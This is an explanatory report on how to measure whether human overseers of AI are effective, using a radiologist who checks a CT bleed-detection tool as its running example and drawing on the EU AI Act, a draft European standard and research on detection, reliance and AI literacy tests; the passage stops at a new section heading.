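# Measuring Effective Human Oversight of AI as Separate Operator Abilities

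## What effective human oversight means and why it is hard to measure

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce the risks it poses. This person is called the overseer, or the operator in older research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Laws and technical standards increasingly require oversight where AI can do serious harm, for example in medicine, hiring and policing, and they usually require it to be "effective". There is much less agreement on how to show that an overseer is effective, partly because "effective" covers several abilities, such as knowing the system's limits, noticing its errors, trusting it only when it is right and stopping it in time.

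*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a radiologist who reads head CT scans with an AI tool that checks for bleeding in the brain. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves urgent-looking scans up the reading queue. The radiologist can accept a flag, ignore it, overrule it, ask a colleague for a second opinion or alert the neurosurgeons. The tool's known weak spots include blurred images, scans taken after surgery, calcium deposits, and scanners or patients unlike those in its training data. If there are too many false alarms, staff stop paying attention to the alerts. A missed bleed is worse, because it delays treatment and a radiologist who trusts the tool may take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

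Suppose someone asks the hospital for evidence that this oversight works. The hospital can easily show that the radiologist attended a training course and that the software has an override function. It may also have gone a year without a serious incident. It is harder to tell whether any of this is evidence that the radiologist would catch the next bleed the software misses, and the answer depends first on what oversight is for.

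### Who counts as an overseer

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it leads to a "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system.

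"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give a person the job of overseer and train them for it. The work is also often spread over several people. In the CT case, a senior radiologist may audit decisions while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. A fall in harm may therefore result from a whole department's work, which makes it hard to use as a measure of one person.

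Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the overseer must recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and at best the human and system together perform better than either would alone. A radiologist who reads scans well during a server failure meets the standard for handover, but may still accept the tool's mistakes when it is running.

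Being present in the process is not enough either. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles that are often confused. In the first, the process cannot produce its result without the human. In the second, the process runs by default, and the human can prevent, change or override the result. They place oversight in the second role and add two conditions: the person must be systematically prepared for the role and actually able to monitor and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Somebody who must click "approve" on every case but never exercises judgement is therefore not an overseer, even though the process cannot finish without them.

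The radiologist is probably both a gate and a switch. If no report leaves the department without a signature, the radiologist is a gate for the report. The radiologist is a switch for the reading queue, because the tool reorders it whether or not anyone agrees. Signed reports are therefore evidence only about the radiologist's role as a gate. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that a person who runs a process can lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest independent review elsewhere in the organisation as one remedy.

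### What the EU AI Act demands, and from when

The best-known legal requirement for effective human oversight is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that software counts as high-risk when it is itself a medical device and must pass an assessment by an outside body. A tool that looks for brain haemorrhage would ordinarily qualify.

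Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article also lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, from understanding the system's limits to halting it.

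The customer, here the hospital, is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its duties separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Deployers must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

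The manufacturer is responsible for whether people can oversee the tool, and the hospital is responsible for whether this radiologist is fit to do so. The manufacturer will probably never meet the radiologist, and the hospital did not design the tool. Neither article contains a competence test or a passing score.

None of this binds the hospital yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 14 and 26.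 The later date applies to the CT tool, but the rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the primary framework for such products. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, has warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

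Standards may eventually define what "effective" means. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and intervene when they should. A checklist is easy to complete, but an organisation can complete it without the oversight working. An empirical test requires expertise to run, its results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as the software and staff change. Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as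 compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards as the best possible.

### Turning an ability into a score

Effective human oversight is hard to test empirically because researchers can't directly observe an operator's understanding of the tool or alertness to its errors. Each is a construct, a property that researchers infer from measurements, as psychologists have long done with intelligence. To measure a construct, researchers have to define what it includes, choose a task on which people who have more of it should do better, and set a scoring rule.

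For the ability to notice the tool's errors, the task might be a set of scans whose correct diagnosis is already known. The tester makes the tool's output wrong on 20 of them and right on the rest. These planted mistakes are seeded errors, and the score is the share of them that the radiologist catches. (A full test would also count correct outputs that the radiologist wrongly rejects, or a person could score 100% by objecting to everything.)

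Reliability is the consistency of such a score. If the same radiologist took a second, equivalent set of scans next week, would the result be similar? A common definition is

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores,

where the observed variance includes both real differences between people and chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that radiologists' true catch rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 equally difficult seeded errors, luck adds so much noise that reliability is only about 0.57. With 80 it rises to about 0.84. A short test may be good enough for comparing large groups and still be a poor basis for deciding whether one particular radiologist may oversee the tool.

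A test score is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it, and a reliable test can still produce invalid scores. A quiz on the tool's manual might rank radiologists in the same order every time but only measure how well they remember manuals. The seeded-error test has a similar weakness if every planted mistake involves a large, obvious bleed, because the results would give little evidence of how well radiologists catch mistakes involving small ones. Validity therefore depends on how a score is used, and a test that is fine for planning a training course may be unfit for licensing.

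Errors are fairly easy to identify in the CT case because later scans or a panel of experts can often settle whether there was a bleed. Langer and colleagues observe that some risks in the AI Act have no such clear ground truth. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so someone testing hiring software may have to argue about which outputs were errors before asking whether anyone noticed them.

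### Why a good record is weak evidence

Counting harm is a poor way to judge an overseer, although it may seem simpler than testing, and reducing harm is what Gaube and colleagues mean by effectiveness. A harm count is an outcome measure, which records what happened to patients. That is what everybody ultimately cares about, but an ability measure is needed to record what a person can do under known conditions. The arithmetic below, which uses invented figures, illustrates the problem with judging overseers by outcomes.

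Let N be the number of patients with a bleed, m the share of bleeds that the tool misses, and d the share of those misses that the radiologist catches. Then

bleeds missed in the end = N × m × (1 − d).

Two hospitals each see 1,000 bleeds a year. In the first, the tool misses 1% of them and the radiologists sign whatever it proposes, so d is zero and ten bleeds go unnoticed. In the second, the tool misses 10%, but the radiologists catch 90% of its misses, so ten bleeds also go unnoticed. The hospitals' records are identical, even though the first has, in effect, no human oversight. If a software update makes the first hospital's tool worse, its radiologists won't catch the additional misses.

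Gaube and colleagues note that overseers sometimes introduce errors of their own, which the formula leaves out. If the radiologists in the second hospital also dismiss 1% of the tool's 900 correct findings, they add nine missed bleeds, for a total of 19. Judged only on outcomes, the hospital with idle overseers then looks nearly twice as good.

A separate problem is that serious harm is rare. Suppose the tool at a third hospital misses 5% of 1,000 bleeds a year, and ten radiologists share the work equally. Each of them faces about five of the tool's misses a year. A careful radiologist who catches 90% of these lets through 0.5 a year on average, and a careless one who catches 70% lets through 1.5. If one missed bleed in ten leads to serious harm, the careful radiologist has about a 95% chance of a year without any, and the careless one about 86%. A year without serious harm is therefore only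 weak evidence that a radiologist is careful.

A deeper difficulty is that "reduced" implies a comparison with what would have happened without the overseer, and the hospital only observes what happened with one. It could compare the tool's original outputs with the radiologists' final reports, which helps when the true diagnosis is later established. But a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed may never be discovered. When the tool is right, there is nothing to correct, so on most days an attentive radiologist and an inattentive one leave the same record. Baum and Laux make the related point that an overseer who watches attentively and rightly leaves an output alone makes no causal difference to that output.

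A test of ability avoids much of this. Twenty seeded errors are as many of the tool's misses as one radiologist in the third hospital would encounter in four years, and every radiologist can be tested on the same twenty. But a test is less realistic than routine work. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the tool in that hospital misses a bleed on about one scan in 200. Errors would be far more frequent in any practical test, and people who know they are being tested tend to look harder. Radiologists who score highly also can't prevent harm if they have no time to look or no authority to object. Outcomes are therefore still worth collecting, but they are better suited to judging a whole service over several years than one person over a few months.

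### One ability or several

To test an operator's ability to oversee AI, the tester has to know how many abilities are involved. Four recur in law and human factors research: understanding, detection, appropriate reliance (accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong) and intervention. Asking whether these four are really separate raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

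The first is the conceptual question of whether a person could have one of these abilities and lack another. This seems possible for understanding and detection. An engineer who built the CT tool may know exactly which scans it misreads but be unable to see a bleed on any of them, while an experienced radiologist who has never opened the manual may spot the missed bleed at once. Detection and appropriate reliance are harder to distinguish. When the tool wrongly marks a scan as clear and the radiologist reports a bleed, the report shows both that the radiologist noticed the error and that they didn't defer to the tool. To separate the two abilities, a tester would need to find people who notice the error and defer to the tool anyway.

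The second question is whether working radiologists who do well on one test also do well on the others. Abilities that differ in concept can still be correlated, perhaps because experience improves all of them. In that case, one good test might stand in for several. If the scores are not correlated, a single overall mark is dangerous, because a radiologist could earn a respectable average while being unable to stop the tool in time.

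Statistical methods can tell these situations apart, but they need reliable tests. With 20 seeded errors and the reliability of 0.57 from the earlier example, two versions of the same test would correlate at only about 0.57, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of two different abilities.

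## How laws, standards and researchers divide oversight into parts

The four abilities of understanding, detection, appropriate reliance and intervention are a condensed version of several longer lists. The EU AI Act has five items, a draft European standard has a dozen or so relevant clauses, one group of researchers has proposed four conditions, and another has proposed five preconditions. The lists overlap but divide oversight differently. They also mix things a person can do with things an employer or manufacturer has to supply. This matters for testing because a radiologist, for example, shouldn't fail a test for lacking something only the hospital can provide.

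### The five items of Article 14

Article 14(4), in the European Commission's published text, requires that the system be provided to the deployer in a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things, lettered (a) to (e).

Item (a) is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. This combines at least two abilities, understanding and monitoring, and "address" arguably adds a third. The engineer who built the CT tool would do well on understanding and badly on monitoring, and a single score for (a) would hide this difference. Compliance advice can also leave out monitoring. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, heads its guidance on (a) "Understanding Capabilities and Limitations" and recommends only the measures in its separate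 transparency guide. A provider who followed that entry alone would write good documentation but do nothing to ensure that anyone notices a fault.

Item (b) is to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it. A radiologist can explain automation bias correctly in a training session and still sign off a wrong "no bleed" result an hour later. A questionnaire would be enough to test the awareness that (b) literally requires, but a test of resistance needs a task that includes wrong outputs, such as the "forced error mode" that AESIA recommends. Item (b) also covers only over-reliance, and not the opposite error of distrusting the tool and rejecting its correct findings. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) analysed the nearly final text of the Act in *On the Quest for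 Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and they think (b) looks out of place. Automation bias is one of many psychological influences on an overseer, along with hindsight bias and exhaustion, and the Act's article leaves out the others.

Item (c) is to interpret the system's output correctly, using whatever tools are available. Unlike (a), it concerns a particular result rather than the system in general. A radiologist may know that calcium deposits confuse the tool without knowing whether a haemorrhage probability of 0.3 is high or low for it. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input, which can matter just as much. It clearly does in the CT case, because the tool's weaknesses include blurred images and scans taken after surgery, which the radiologist can recognise only by looking at the scan itself.

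Items (d) and (e) both concern action. Under (d), the overseer can decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under (e), the overseer can intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure. A radiologist who rejects one false alarm leaves the tool running for the next patient, and switching the tool off does not correct the wrong reports that colleagues have already signed. Different people may also do the two jobs. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist changes the report, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Neither item sets a time limit, although a correction made after the patient has gone home is of little use.

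All five items describe what an overseer must be "enabled" to do. The provider therefore has to design and supply the system in a certain way, but it can meet this duty without any particular overseer passing a test. Suppose a manufacturer tests 30 radiologists on its CT tool and 27 reach an agreed score for catching its errors. That is decent evidence that the tool enables radiologists to oversee it, but it doesn't show that a given radiologist can. A hospital that employs one of the other three would have an ineffective overseer even though the product complies. The Act separately requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the Act doesn't specify which of the five things the overseer has to be competent at.

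The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the duty further. Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every system needs every measure in full, so someone has to decide case by case which measures apply and how strictly. They describe Article 14(4) as "a loose collection of items" with little consistent structure. The items range from a stop button, which is very concrete, to a proper understanding of limitations, which is open to many interpretations.

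### The draft European standard

A technical standard could make the items more precise. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) explains the legal incentive to follow one. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal. The candidate for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard that a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is developing.

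Human oversight got its own draft standard in stages. In December 2025, AESIA still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a project page at the Serbian standards institute, shows that Part 3 covered both transparency and oversight in March 2026. By August, it covered only oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's page for the draft, lists 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public comment period.

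DIN sells the full draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The draft divides oversight more finely than the Act does. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, so the drafters evidently saw that one doesn't guarantee the other. Another clause covers the reaction timeframe, which Article 14 lacks, and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Output interpretation has its own clauses, including one on training material. The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.

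The functions for intervening are grouped into disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. In ordinary usage, a radiologist disregards a tool's flag by ignoring it and overrides it by entering a different finding. Reversing means undoing something the tool did, such as moving a scan back up the queue after the tool moved it down. These actions need different controls, and a person could easily know how to do one and not another.

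The headings on the free pages don't show whom the provider must test for automation bias, on what task, or what result is good enough, which are the details that matter most for measurement. The testing clause is less than a page long, because it and the next clause both start on page 21. The only heading about reviewers' competency concerns remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance), for which the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm each match. BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft on its page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a hospital probably won't find a pass mark for its radiologists there.

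The draft was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing, updated on 21 October, the only harmonised standard published for the Act so far covered quality management, and the rest were under development. The enquiry on Part 3 had closed two weeks earlier. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for Part 3, an objection to the bias-testing clause, for example, might not change the first edition.

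Outsiders can't follow the drafting closely either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that ongoing standardisation projects are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November that the Commission make the process more open. Publishing a standard wouldn't settle what "effective" means. Sterz and colleagues note that a standard creates only a presumption, so in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the oversight measures were effective under Article 14(1).

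The two main worldwide standards organisations are also drafting guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, which organisations can choose whether to follow. ISO/IEC (2024) defined its subject as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", for all types of organisations and throughout a system's life cycle. It extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of AI systems. ISO/IEC (2025) moved it to the draft international standard stage in November 2025, and the enquiry in Germany ran until 16 February 2026. Its scope is wider than that of the European draft, but dividing oversight into "control" and "monitoring" is too coarse to determine what to test. Conforming to it would not by itself bring the Act's legal presumption, which only harmonised standards provide.

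### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Researchers have tried to derive the parts of oversight from its purpose. Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and identify four conditions for a person to do that reliably. An action that would avert the risk must exist, and the person must be able to carry it out, know that it is needed and want to do it.

Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides none, and neither does an override that the organisation routinely ignores. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through on it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that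 a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseeing a university admissions system who meets the other three conditions but deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour.

They claim that an overseer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold. They also argue that the first three amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A radiologist whose override button is broken would therefore not be morally responsible for failing to override, but might still be legally responsible.

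There is a strong case that the conditions are necessary, since it is easy to see how oversight fails when any one of them is missing. Whether they are sufficient is harder to assess, because the definitions allow almost any failure to be redescribed as a missing condition. For example, a well-trained, rested and conscientious radiologist who overlooks a faint bleed doesn't know about the bleed and so, by definition, lacks sufficient knowledge of the situation. The case therefore doesn't count as a counterexample. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of "sufficient" and "fitting" by arguing that different settings need different levels. They leave open how much is enough in a given setting, which a tester has to specify.

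Their treatment of competence creates another difficulty for testing people. They exclude competence from the definition because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which overlaps with their existing conditions. They agree that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective. But competence is fairly stable, while their conditions can change within hours. A radiologist may lack self-control at the end of a night shift and regain it after a day's rest. A test taken in the morning may therefore measure the ability well but poorly predict whether the condition holds at night.

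### Five preconditions for monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by process into monitoring, which has three preconditions, and intervention, which has two. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. A bleed that the CT tool has missed can get past the radiologist if any of the five preconditions is not met.

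Information availability is whether the relevant cues reach the overseer in time. If the tool reports "no bleed" without a probability, the radiologist lacks a cue that might have prompted a second look. Information detection is whether the overseer notices the available cues, such as a faint bright area that the tool didn't highlight. Information interpretation is whether the overseer weighs the cues correctly and judges how likely and how serious the problem is. The bright area could be blood or a harmless calcium deposit. Oversight capability is whether the overseer can act, and intervention feasibility is whether a suitable action is available and workable at that moment, given its effort, cost and risks.

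These preconditions are more useful than the four conditions for diagnosing failures, because each suggests a different remedy. A hospital can fix poor availability by changing the display and poor interpretation by training, and it would waste money if it confused the two. Sterz and colleagues put all three monitoring steps under epistemic access.

Oversight capability is the weak point of the scheme. Gaube and colleagues define it to include the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, coordination with other overseers, and situation awareness (a correct understanding of what is going on). A low score could therefore mean that the radiologist lacks the right login, the right training or the willingness to intervene. Situation awareness depends on monitoring, so a radiologist who overlooks a cue will tend to score badly on both detection and capability. The two scores would then correlate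 partly because of how the researchers defined them, even if noticing errors and carrying out interventions were separate skills.

The two research schemes fit together well, but that is only weak evidence that either is right, because Gaube and colleagues build explicitly on the earlier paper, and Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers.

### How the lists map onto four abilities

The table assigns the parts of each list to the four abilities or their surrounding conditions. Some parts appear more than once because they cover more than one of these.

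| | Article 14(4) | Draft prEN 18229-3 | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | (a) capacities and limitations; (c) interpreting output | Output interpretation; training material | Epistemic access | Information interpretation |
| Detection | (a) monitoring and detecting anomalies | Retrospective review; continuous monitoring | Epistemic access; self-control, as staying attentive | Information detection |
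| Appropriate reliance | (b) awareness of automation bias; (d) deciding to reject an output | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Epistemic access; self-control | Information interpretation, as weighing the output against other evidence |
| Intervention | (a) addressing anomalies; (d) carrying out the rejection; (e) intervening or stopping | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition | Self-control, as following through | Oversight capability, the skill part |
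| Conditions that are not abilities | Design and tools that "enable" the overseer | Reaction timeframe; infeasibility of real-time intervention; overload and conflict | Causal power; fitting intentions | Information availability; intervention feasibility; authority and willingness |

Understanding covers both general knowledge of the system and the ability to interpret a particular output, because a tester can check both with questions that have known answers. AESIA also groups (a) with (c) under understanding. Information interpretation may not fit here, because Gaube and colleagues use the term to include judging how serious a problem is, which is close to deciding what to do about it.

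Detection is separate from understanding in this report, although Sterz and colleagues would put both under epistemic access. They are separate because someone who overlooks errors needs practice on cases, and more reading about the tool wouldn't help.

Appropriate reliance has the weakest support in the lists. None of them contains it as a single item, and Gaube and colleagues treat it as a requirement of synergy, their most demanding form of effectiveness, rather than as a precondition. In the table, it combines the Act's items on automation bias and on rejecting outputs, because both concern how much weight a person gives the system. AESIA groups the same two items with stopping the system, under autonomy, while Sterz and colleagues connect automation bias with epistemic access and self-control. It would also be reasonable to drop the row and treat automation bias as one cause of poor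 detection, but a detection score can miss people who see an error and defer to the tool anyway, as well as people who reject correct outputs.

Intervention includes both correcting one output and stopping the whole system, since both require acting before harm occurs. The draft standard likewise puts all four of its functions under one clause. The Act separates correcting from stopping, and a tester should probably report them separately too, because an operator's success at correcting reports, a frequent task, is poor evidence that they can shut down a tool, which they rarely have to do. Item (d) involves both reliance, in choosing to reject an output, and intervention, in getting the rejection into the patient's record in time.

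The last row contains whatever can change while the person's abilities stay the same. For example, a hospital can grant or withdraw authority, and a manufacturer can add a missing cue with a software update. The reaction timeframe belongs there because the hazard sets it, although it also determines how fast an overseer has to be to pass an intervention test. Willingness and fitting intentions are harder to place because they belong to the person, but wanting to intervene is different from being able to. Self-control could have gone in either part of the table. It looks like an ability because some people are better than others at staying attentive, but almost anyone will lose attention if a shift is long and boring enough.

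## Understanding the system's limits and reading its outputs

Items (a) and (c) of Article 14 cover two kinds of understanding: knowing where a particular AI system fails and reading a given output correctly. An overseer may also know how AI works in general, for example that models often do badly on data unlike their training data. Article 14 doesn't mention this general knowledge, but having it probably makes the other two kinds easier to learn, and its tests are the best developed.

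### General knowledge of AI

Researchers call general knowledge of AI, along with some skill in using it, AI literacy. An objective test of AI literacy has questions with right and wrong answers. *GLAT* (2024) introduced one with 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of such measures, reports that its developers validated it with 355 students and found an internal consistency of 0.80. (Internal consistency is a form of reliability that depends on how well the questions agree with one another.)

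Some people get multiple-choice questions right by luck. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) therefore used GLAT with a correction for guessing, which in its standard form is

corrected score = R − W ÷ (C − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Someone who knows 12 of the 20 answers and guesses the other eight from four options will get about two of those right and six wrong. The raw score is 14 and the corrected score is 14 − 6 ÷ 3 = 12.

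*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced AICOS, a 51-question test for adults outside universities. A 12-question version has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, and according to Verí the median person gets eight right. A hospital could use it to compare a radiologist with the general public. But neither version covers head scans, so a high score mainly suggests that the radiologist could follow the CT tool's manual.

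There is some evidence that these tests predict behaviour. In the GLAT research, 83 people took the test, rated their own proficiency with ChatGPT and did tasks with a chatbot's help. GLAT scores predicted how well they did the tasks, even after the researchers controlled for baseline performance, but the self-ratings did not. However, doing well with a chatbot's help is different from catching its mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out a related flaw in research on people working with AI. Researchers often don't check how well the AI does the tasks alone. It does many of them well, so a person could get a good score by passing on whatever it produced.

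### Why self-ratings are a poor substitute

Most instruments ask people how well they understand AI, which is easier than testing them. Verí cites a 2024 review in which 13 of 16 AI literacy scales relied on self-report. But people's self-ratings are almost unrelated to their test scores.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers in Taiwan both self-report scales and a test. One self-report item asked whether they agreed that they were skilled in using AI for daily tasks. One test question asked which of four classroom tasks best suited a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Correlations between the self-report scales and the test scales ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. One group of 43 teachers overrated themselves, and another of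 59 underrated themselves.

Verí pooled three other studies and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. But a noisy test probably doesn't explain the result, since AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with another objective test and at 0.04 with self-ratings.

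People are also poor at judging how well they have done on a task with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50. Their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so it would be little help in identifying wrong answers. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, slightly more than the people using it.

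Participants in a second study could earn a bonus for accurate self-assessment, and one group worked without AI. The 245 AI users overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and the 207 people without AI by 3.9. The AI raised scores, but it probably didn't cause most of the overestimation. The first study had suggested a larger effect, but its comparison group came from older research. The model dates from May 2024, and current ones would probably solve far more of these problems, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

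Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. In the second study, technical understanding of AI correlated at 0.20 with overestimation and at −0.04 with the number of problems solved. However, participants rated their own literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. People who tend to rate themselves highly would do so on both the questionnaire and the estimate of their performance, which could produce the correlation even if knowledge had no effect. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to doubt self-ratings than to doubt the value of AI literacy training.

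A hospital could correct radiologists' self-ratings by marking everyone down a little only if people consistently overrated themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 learners, participants underestimated their scores on a later test by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points out of six, depending on the group. Self-assessment is still worth measuring alongside a real test, because mistakes in it may affect oversight. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on an AI less appropriately than people who judged themselves accurately.

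### Predicting where the system will fail

An AI can have blind spots even when its overall performance matches a person's (Kelly et al., 2023). The radiologist therefore needs to know which scans the CT tool gets wrong, not just that it is 95% accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn a system's "error boundary", their term for the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

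The participants were online workers who saw objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended a verdict on whether each object was defective. Workers could accept it, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no gain or loss. The researchers had generated the correct verdicts at random, so the only way to earn much was to learn when Marvin failed. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after about 45 rounds worked out that colour didn't matter.

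Workers did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors and worse when the objects had more visible features. They still improved when Marvin was sometimes right inside the error region. But they barely improved when he was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round. Confusion may not fully explain this, because workers lost very little money by being cautious. At these stakes, accepting Marvin's answer pays only if he is right more than 80% of the time, and outside the region it earned an average of just one cent per object. Each condition had only 25 workers. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

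The CT tool resembles the hard case. It presumably misreads some blurred scans but not others, and sometimes misreads a clear one. Radiologists also don't find out within seconds whether it was right. If most radiologists can't learn where the tool fails, the manufacturer has a design problem that testing individual radiologists won't fix.

A tester can measure this knowledge directly with a prediction task, in which the radiologist sees new scans without the tool's output and gives the probability that the tool will be right about each one. The scans must be chosen carefully, because if the tool is right about most of them, a radiologist could do well by giving every scan a high probability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which had people predict a model's outputs, balanced the cases by whether the model was correct. Otherwise people could have succeeded by guessing the true answer,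 since a good model usually gives it.

A suitable way to score these probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability that the tool is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Squaring makes honesty the best policy. A radiologist who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, and of 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

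In an invented example, two radiologists read six scans using a tool that is right on three and wrong on the other three.

| Scan | Tool | A's probability | A's penalty | B's probability | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image, no bleed | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Sharp image, large bleed | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Small calcium deposit | right | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
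| Large calcium deposit | wrong | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Blurred image | wrong | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Scan after surgery | wrong | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.09** | | **0.20** |

Radiologist A knows most of the tool's weak spots but is too suspicious of small calcium deposits. Radiologist B knows only about blurred images. Someone who knows nothing about the tool can score 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time, and B does only slightly better than that.

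Someone who answers 0.95 for every scan gets 0.45 on these six. On ordinary scans, if the tool is right 95% of the time, the same person would get about 0.05 and look like an expert, which is why the test uses a balanced set. The tester should also tell the radiologists that the tool fails on half of the scans, because otherwise they lose points for correctly believing that it usually works. A real test would need many more than six scans to be reliable, for the same reasons as with seeded errors.

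### Reading a particular output

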